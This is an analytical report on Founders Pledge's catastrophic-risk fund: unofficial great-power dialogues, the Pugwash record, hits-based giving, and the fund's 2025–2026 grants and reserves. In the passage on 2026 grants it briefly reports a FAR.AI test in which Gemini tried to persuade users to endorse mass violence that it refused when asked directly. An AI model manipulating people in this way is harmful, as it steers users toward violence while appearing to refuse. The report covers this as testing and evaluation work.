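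The same meetings train experts who may later join a government, and they let officials test a proposal without risking the embarrassment of a formal refusal. They can also continue when an administration loses interest in diplomacy, so the next one doesn't have to start again.

Ruhl thinks the strongest argument is that dialogues bring neglected dangers to the attention of several governments at once. Western donors can't easily fund policy groups in China, because of legal restrictions and suspicion of foreign influence, but they can pay for a meeting that well-connected Chinese experts attend. A session usually costs $100,000 to $300,000, so the $1 million to $4 million a year that philanthropists spend on backchannels involving the US would pay for between 3 and 40.

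The last use is communication in a crisis. In 2020, parts of the Chinese military apparently believed that the US was about to attack in the South China Sea. A former US official told Ruhl that China raised this fear through unofficial dialogues and that it reached the Pentagon's leaders, who called their Chinese counterparts to say no attack was coming. But this account of how the fear reached the Pentagon comes from one unnamed person, and US intelligence may have learned of it by other means.

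Ruhl leaves out the argument, popular with many organisers, that contact between groups reduces prejudice. A 2006 meta-analysis found a correlation of about −0.2 between contact and prejudice, but Ruhl doubts that results from settings such as student dormitories apply to states, or that changing a few participants' attitudes would change a nation's.

### What can go wrong

Ruhl doesn't think contact alone is enough, so he tells funders to check three things. The topic should matter for extreme risks. The organisers should be able to attract people whom decision-makers listen to, ideally from both American parties. And there should be a route into policy, such as briefings for officials after each session. Founders Pledge doesn't recommend dialogues with no link to policymaking. It thinks business-class flights, good hotels and evening drinks can be worth paying for, because senior people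 are more likely to come and participants speak more freely away from the official sessions.

Dialogues that influence policy can also feed false information into it. A delegation might exaggerate its country's military capabilities, speeding up the arms race the talks are meant to slow. One person told Ruhl that some dialogues are "stacked with collectors" from Chinese intelligence. Ruhl sees an advantage in this, since reassurance may reach Beijing faster through spies, but only if participants don't reveal anything they shouldn't. Badly run talks can also interfere with official diplomacy. During the Cold War, Soviet and East German intelligence agencies funded and infiltrated Western peace groups, and dialogues could attract similar operations.

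Founders Pledge recommends that dialogue organisers warn participants beforehand, question them afterwards about what they heard, ask for evidence of important claims, put some topics off limits and keep their own governments informed. Organisers could spot coordinated deception more easily if they compared notes across dialogues, but Ruhl found little sharing of this kind. Founders Pledge has since backed the Conclave, a twice-yearly forum meant to connect dialogues among the US, Russia and China.

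Some problems are harder to fix. Ruhl says funders should ideally come from neutral countries, and the fund, which a former US diplomat led in early 2026, doesn't obviously fit that description. Governments can also shut the talks down. *Risks from great-power competition* (Nedal, 2019) lists tighter restrictions on non-governmental organisations among the effects of rivalry, so dialogues may be hardest to hold when they would be most useful.

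### Pugwash and the missile treaty

The best historical evidence comes from the Pugwash Conferences, which began in 1957 as meetings of scientists from both sides of the Cold War. They may have helped bring about the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the US and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences against nuclear missiles.

American scientists argued that limiting missile defences could make countries safer, because a country facing a missile shield would build more missiles to get past it. In a crisis, each side would also be tempted to strike first, because its shield would then have to stop only the missiles the other side had left.

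Ruhl's main source on Pugwash is *Unarmed Forces*, a book by the political scientist Matthew Evangelista. Evangelista traced this idea from the American scientists to their Soviet colleagues and then to the Soviet leadership. Its spread to the Soviet scientists is fairly well documented. In January 1964 the head of the Soviet delegation was deeply sceptical of the argument. Two Americans who knew him said he was more sympathetic by later that year, after more informal meetings.

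The evidence that the scientists persuaded Soviet leaders is weaker. They had access to Leonid Brezhnev and other leaders, who later used the same argument in public and in private. But there is hardly any record of what the scientists told them, and American officials were making the argument too. Evangelista thinks no other motive was strong enough to explain the Soviet decision. But the leaders may have concluded that missile defence wouldn't work and been glad to trade it for an agreement they wanted anyway, in which case Pugwash made little difference.

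People study Pugwash because it looks like one of the greatest successes of unofficial diplomacy. Even if it clearly succeeded, it would show how much a dialogue might achieve but not how often dialogues fail. Its circumstances were also unusual. American and Soviet scientists had almost no other way to discuss security in 1957, the Soviet participants had excellent connections, and the leadership was already interested in arms control. Ruhl notes that China's system, like the Soviet one, concentrates power in a few people whom a trusted adviser might persuade, but he calls the comparison a major uncertainty.

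### What outsiders have found

Allen, Badr and colleagues interviewed 80 organisers and participants for *Bridging Divides* (2013), a Princeton workshop report on the Middle East. They found that independent observers had rarely tried to measure whether such talks work. They rejected the common excuse that measurement is impossible, since organisers could at least survey participants before and after the talks, and said funders should require outside evaluators.

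The workshop participants did find encouraging cases. Several ideas that former US officials had developed in unofficial talks with Iranians, including limits on uranium enrichment and closer inspections, reappeared in the interim nuclear agreement of 2013. Iran's foreign minister had taken part in such talks. But the participants expected much less from such talks when the parties, or the outside powers backing them, gained from continuing the conflict. This may be a problem for the fund, because Founders Pledge itself worries about states' incentives to compete.

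The workshop also pointed to a statistical study by Tobias Böhmelt that covers 345 unofficial mediation efforts in 70 conflicts. Böhmelt found that official and unofficial mediation worked better together than either did alone. Founders Pledge puts the combination at about 1.2 times as effective as official mediation alone. This is weak evidence, as Founders Pledge recognizes, because unofficial talks may be more common in conflicts where both sides are already willing to settle.

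AI capabilities are harder to verify than the nuclear weapons Pugwash dealt with. Satellites can count missile silos, but they can't show what software can do, so each side has to rely more on what the other tells it. Ruhl says a dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University in Beijing has helped the two sides reach a common understanding of terms such as "autonomy", and thinks this may influence the official talks. *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, a commentary from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, calls international efforts so far disjointed and reactive. It endorses a proposed global compact with shared definitions of extreme risks and minimum safeguards against them. Unofficial experts can do much of the work on definitions, but only governments can accept the safeguards, which might slow down a technology they see as vital to their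 security.

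## Do the fund's grants follow its stated principles?

Unofficial talks might prevent a war or achieve nothing, and an outsider often could not tell which. The fund accepts this uncertainty when it makes hits-based bets. In *Election Candidate*, a fundraising page, Ruhl (2023) wrote that the fund prioritized such bets, "often via policy advocacy".

The approach comes from Open Philanthropy, which argued in a 2016 essay that a few enormous successes may account for much of the good that philanthropy does. It was willing to fund work that was more than 90% likely to fail. In its example, one $1 million grant is certain to prevent 500 deaths, while another has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and otherwise does nothing. Both prevent 500 deaths on average, so Open Philanthropy would consider them equally promising. But if the second grant's true chance of success is 2%, it prevents only 100 deaths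 on average, a fifth as many as the first.

It's hard to tell from results alone whether a grant's chance of success was 10% or 2%. If a funder makes ten independent grants with a 10% chance of success each, there is a 35% chance that all ten fail. With a 2% chance each, it's 82%. So neither ten failures in a row nor one success would be strong evidence of how well the funder chose. A better test is to write down the odds before each grant and compare them with what happened over many grants, including the failures. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, the current version of the essay, says the organization's staff make such forecasts and track them. It also names disappointments, such as advocacy for pandemic preparedness after COVID-19, which failed to secure most of the proposed government funding.

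Without a test like this, hits-based giving is easy to abuse. The Effective Altruism Forum post *How many hits does hits-based giving get* warns that with poor selection it could amount to giving at random, and that the famous successes may be outnumbered by forgotten failures. A comment on another post, *High-risk high-reward philanthropy*, points out that the comparison with venture capital fails because a company rarely has negative value for its shareholders, while a grant can make a catastrophe more likely.

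### The 2025 grants

The fund made ten grants in 2025, totalling $1.68 million. Founders Pledge classes about 55% of the money as funding for diplomatic channels, 30% for research and journalism, and 15% for "risk mitigation capacity", which mostly means training experts and placing them in government. Founders Pledge gives a short reason for each grant but doesn't say which principle it serves, so the last column below is an interpretation.

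| Recipient and purpose | Amount | Principle behind the published reason |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Nonproliferation Studies and American Enterprise Institute: ending a nuclear war | $400,000 | Neglectedness, active grantmaking |
| Pacific Forum: US-China-Russia dialogue | $250,000 | Great-power relations |
| Center for a New American Security: Northeast Asia AI dialogue | $250,000 | Neglectedness, leverage over the chip supply |
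| INHR: US-China talks on AI and biosecurity | $200,000 | Great-power relations |
| Institute for Progress: government placement in AI and biosecurity | $150,000 | Leverage through government |
| Institute for Security and Technology: planning for US-China talks on advanced AI | $140,000 | Great-power relations, seed money |
| Tarbell Center: AI journalism | $100,000 | Leverage through public opinion |
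| Arms Control Negotiation Academy: AI in its curriculum | $100,000 | Neglectedness |
| Brookings and Hoover: briefings from US-China AI talks | $50,000 | Leverage through government |
| Inter Mediate: nuclear backchannels | $40,000 | Great-power relations, co-funding |

Five of the ten grants, worth $680,000, support talks that include the US and China or help the results reach officials. That fits the fund's emphasis on great powers. The grants fit its advice on biosecurity less well. Giving What We Can's *Founders Pledge* entry lists earlier grants for putting better protective equipment in the US national stockpile and for a workshop on such equipment in Southeast Asia. The fund made no such grants in 2025, and biology came up only in connection with AI. Coefficient's large biosecurity budget might explain the change, but Founders Pledge doesn't give that reason.

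The war-termination project follows the fund's stated principles most closely. According to Founders Pledge's *Impact Summary* (2026), the fund made the grant in May, after its managers helped write the proposal. The grant pays for a year of research and advocacy by Jeffrey Lewis at the Center for Nonproliferation Studies and Kori Schake at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. Their subjects include how enemies could communicate during a nuclear war, "dead hand" systems that could retaliate after a country's leaders are dead, and the effect of AI agents on negotiations. The project accounted for almost a quarter of the fund's grants for the year, while right of boom work gets at most one-thirtieth of nuclear philanthropy by Ruhl's count.

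Founders Pledge's *Reducing global catastrophic risks*, a later account of the year, says that the grant paid for a community of experts to explore ways of ending a nuclear war. It doesn't name any proposal they produced or any official who took one up. That isn't surprising so soon after a one-year research grant, but it means that only the choice of subject can be judged so far.

The Pacific Forum grant helped launch a dialogue among American, Russian and Chinese experts on nuclear weapons, grand strategy and catastrophic risks. Founders Pledge argues that governments need such conversations but find them hard to start. This published reason covers only the topic, one of the three things Ruhl tells funders to check. Pacific Forum's earlier nuclear talks with China may have reassured the fund that the organisers could attract influential people. The small Brookings-Hoover grant addresses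 influence and the route into policy more directly, because it paid for briefings for administration officials and brought a conservative institution into an existing dialogue.

The Northeast Asia dialogue is a stranger choice for a fund that wants to calm great-power rivalry, because it includes the US, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan but not China. Founders Pledge argues that the three Asian participants control much of the world's capacity to make advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and that they had no standing forum for discussing the risks of advanced AI. That is a good argument that the dialogue has leverage and was neglected. But the agenda includes export controls, and Chinese officials could easily see such talks as a plan to contain China. The dialogue might make AI safer while worsening the rivalry, and Founders Pledge doesn't discuss how it weighed these effects.

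### A turn towards AI regulation

In the first half of 2026 the fund's announced grants moved further from diplomacy. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes five grants, three of them for better ways to test AI models:

- $500,000 to FAR.AI, an AI safety research group, to develop tests of whether models manipulate people, for a consortium serving the EU AI Office.
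- $200,000 to Apart Research for a team running similar tests for the same office.
- $63,000 to the EvalEval Coalition for a public dashboard that lets people compare test results across models and companies.

The EU AI Office was due to gain powers to enforce rules on general-purpose AI on 2 August. Founders Pledge argued that the office lacked the means to test for manipulation, and that Google was the only major developer whose published safety framework tracked manipulation as a formal capability. A FAR.AI test had already found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, even though it refused the same request when made directly. In response, Google built its own tests and, by Founders Pledge's account, cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points.

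These grants fit the fund's promise to move quickly and find neglected approaches within a well-funded field. If the EU would otherwise have paid for the same tests later, the grants may only have brought them forward by a few months. The grant list Founders Pledge published that summer dates both manipulation grants to June, which was late for Apart's six-month project to inform enforcement in August, unless Apart had already started work.

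The other two grants were meant to protect and coordinate existing work. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, received $100,000 for polling and media work to defend the UK's AI safety institutions. Future Matters, a Berlin nonprofit, received about $300,000 to run coordination groups for roughly 130 organisations. Founders Pledge justified the Future Matters grant by saying that dozens of groups had responded separately to the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, duplicating work and contradicting each other in public.

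Founders Pledge says the five grants total over $1 million. They add up to $1.16 million, but $200,000 of that came from the wider Founders Pledge community, so the fund itself seems to have paid about $965,000.

All five grants fit the AI portfolio in the 2026 programme. They fit less easily with the programme's claim that a single thesis about great-power cooperation unites all its portfolios, because Founders Pledge doesn't mention China or great-power relations in its case for them. Comparable tests might one day help rivals check that each is keeping to an agreement, but Founders Pledge doesn't argue this.

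The fund returned to its older theme in October with three smaller grants totalling $250,000. Founders Pledge lists $100,000 to continue the Asilomar Dialogues on AI and nuclear risk, with the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab and the UN's disarmament research institute. Another $80,000 pays for work on how a conflict in space could lead to nuclear war, including discussions with a Shanghai institute and a US-Russia exercise about a nuclear-armed anti-satellite weapon. The last $70,000 is for a feasibility study of an independent centre that would track objects in orbit, so that governments don't mistake an accident for an attack on the satellites that help control nuclear weapons.

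This brings the announced grants for 2026 to about $1.2 million, roughly 80% for AI testing and governance and 20% for the October projects. In 2025, by contrast, diplomacy alone received 55%.

### Earlier grants, and who paid for them

Some of the projects that best illustrate the fund's ideas used little or none of its money. One is "Averting Armageddon", a three-year project at the Carnegie Endowment that looks for ways to stop a limited nuclear war from escalating. Founders Pledge based it on Ruhl's nuclear research, and Hannah Yang, the communications lead for Founders Pledge's research team, also gave the MacArthur Foundation's departure from the field as a reason for the grant. The project received an advised grant of $2,504,000, more than the fund itself granted in all of 2025.

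The $3 million advised grant from October 2023 almost certainly launched the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, which develops ways to screen orders for synthetic DNA, because Yang gives the same sum, year and purpose. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a large nonprofit, brought the idea to Founders Pledge, so the managers didn't have to find a project themselves.

Outside donors also paid the $200,000 that restarted Pacific Forum's US-China nuclear dialogue in 2023. Founders Pledge's *Reducing global risks* says it was the only unofficial dialogue between the two countries focused on strategic nuclear issues, and that the grant let its members meet in person for the first time in five years. The neglect argument is strong here, because the talks were close to collapse for lack of money. Founders Pledge's appeal for donations to the fund, *Reduce Global Catastrophic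 Risks this Giving Season*, presents what appears to be the same grant as an example of the fund's work, although outside donors paid for it. The appeal also lists coal plants in China as a fund priority, evidently a mistake carried over from a climate appeal.

Six Founders Pledge members and the fund together gave $550,000 to launch Global Shield, which lobbies governments to prepare for catastrophes of every kind. Founders Pledge hasn't published the fund's share. Open Philanthropy's *Global Shield* describes two separate grants totaling $2,320,000 over two years.

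Founders Pledge credits Global Shield with congressional action that led to a RAND assessment of catastrophic risks for the US Department of Homeland Security. This is probably too much credit. RAND published the assessment after Global Shield held a summit in September 2024, but people at the summit discussed how to carry out a law on catastrophic risk that Congress had already passed. RAND might well have done the assessment without Global Shield. Global Shield seems to deserve more credit for a new review of the government's emergency continuity plans, since Founders Pledge says Global Shield worked with Congress to require it.

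The fund's managers also worked with the US National Academy of Sciences to design the Conclave, the forum for organisers of great-power dialogues. It began with a $429,000 grant in 2024 and has since attracted other funders. Their support is some evidence that active grantmaking can create projects that other donors find worthwhile, but it isn't evidence that the projects reduce risk.

### The nuclear consortium

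The Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers works in almost the opposite way. It invites open applications, and its members decide together what to support. It made 12 awards from nearly 500 applications, or about one in 40. The average award was about $453,000, well above the fund's usual grant.

Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) names each project's supporters. It lists Founders Pledge only once, with Carnegie, for Inter Mediate's $440,000 project on crisis channels. The fund contributed about $40,000, less than 1% of the $5.44 million in the first round, though Founders Pledge helped to create the consortium and may have influenced its choices.

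The awards also affect the fund's claims about neglect. One gave New America, a think tank, $650,000 for a project on whether deterrence can be restored after it fails. That grant alone is 12% of the round, about four times Ruhl's highest estimate of right of boom work's share of the whole field. Three others, worth $1.36 million, concern nuclear weapons and outer space. When the fund spent $150,000 on space in October, its partners had already committed about nine times as much. The fund's space projects may still fill gaps, especially the discussions in China, but the subject was no longer overlooked.

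### What the published reasons leave out

Founders Pledge's explanations of its 2025 and 2026 grants are mostly a paragraph or two long. They describe why a problem matters and often why others neglect it, but they don't include a probability of success, a cost-effectiveness estimate, or the alternatives the managers rejected. Founders Pledge comes closest to such an estimate when it says that INHR's dialogues remain "one of the most cost-effective approaches" to shaping international discussion of AI and biotechnology, but it gives no figure to support this. The 2025 report doesn't name any past grant that failed or disappointed.

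Some of this reasoning may exist in private. In a comment on Giving What We Can's *GWWC's 2024 evaluations of evaluators* (2024), Matt Lerner, the research director of Founders Pledge, who now leads its catastrophic risks programme, described how staff assessed grants for its separate global health fund. They estimated cost-effectiveness in nearly every case, used the result as a guide rather than a rule, and recorded other considerations in an internal template. The catastrophic risks fund may do something similar. Secrecy is also sometimes justified, since publishing who attends a backchannel could end it.

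Open Philanthropy also defended giving only brief public reasons for grants in its original essay. It argued that funders who must justify every grant in writing will drift towards projects that are easy to explain, which other donors probably support already. But the fund could still publish a percentage and a date as a short forecast for each grant, even with the recipient's name removed.

Another commenter on the 2024 evaluation gave an example that shows why this would help. Suppose 100 projects are all worth about 10 units, and a hurried funder's estimates are off by a random amount, typically around 3 units. If the funder picks the 16 projects with the highest estimates, it will believe they are worth about 13 units or more, although they are no better than the rest. Lerner agreed that uncertainty inflates estimates in this way. Managers who choose the most exciting proposals by judgement,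 without written numbers, will also tend to be too optimistic about them, and they can find out by how much only if they record what they expected.

### More money than grants

Donors gave the fund $8.25 million in 2025, about three-quarters of everything it had received since it opened. It granted $1.68 million that year and had more than four times that amount, $7.46 million, left in early December. Founders Pledge referred to "strong funding in late 2025" and said it would spend the vast majority of the money "in the coming quarters".

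Late gifts are a reasonable explanation for a large year-end balance, and a fund that wants to respond to crises needs some cash in reserve. But the announced 2026 grants come to only about a sixth of that balance, though the fund may have made others. Philanthropists currently spend $1 million to $4 million a year on backchannels involving the US, and the balance could have covered all of that spending for roughly two to seven years. So in late 2025 the fund lacked suitable projects, or staff time to develop them, more than it lacked money. A new donation was more likely to go unspent until the managers found an urgent gap than to fill one immediately.

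The earlier accounts are also hard to reconcile. The 2025 report implies that donors had given about $2.7 million before that year, but *Reducing global risks*, which seems to date from early 2025, puts the figure at $5.1 million. Gifts in the first months of 2025 could explain the difference, or Founders Pledge may have counted contributions in different ways.

### Has anyone evaluated the fund?

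Giving What We Can (GWWC) dropped its recommendation of the fund under its new rule about evaluators. Townsend (2023), in *Evaluation report — Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund*, wrote that GWWC hadn't yet evaluated the Founders Pledge fund but aimed to do so the next year. In 2024 GWWC looked at Founders Pledge's global health fund instead, and decided not to recommend that fund as competitive with GiveWell, the leading evaluator of global health charities. *GWWC's 2025 evaluations of evaluators* (2025) covered GiveWell and the Happier Lives Institute.

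The plan was delayed again in 2026. In *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026), Giving What We Can says it approached eight potential evaluators of work on catastrophic risks, and only Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund was available and ready. It hopes to evaluate several others in early 2027. The need for these evaluations is greater now because the two catastrophic risk funds it had relied on since 2023 are closing.

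Evaluators would probably learn more about the managers' process than about their results. Townsend found that experts in this field often disagree about whether a grant does good or harm, and that there is little direct feedback on what worked. His team could spend only about ten working days on each organisation, including planning and discussion. Even so, they saw private reasoning behind some of Longview's grants, which is more than donors to the Founders Pledge fund can see.
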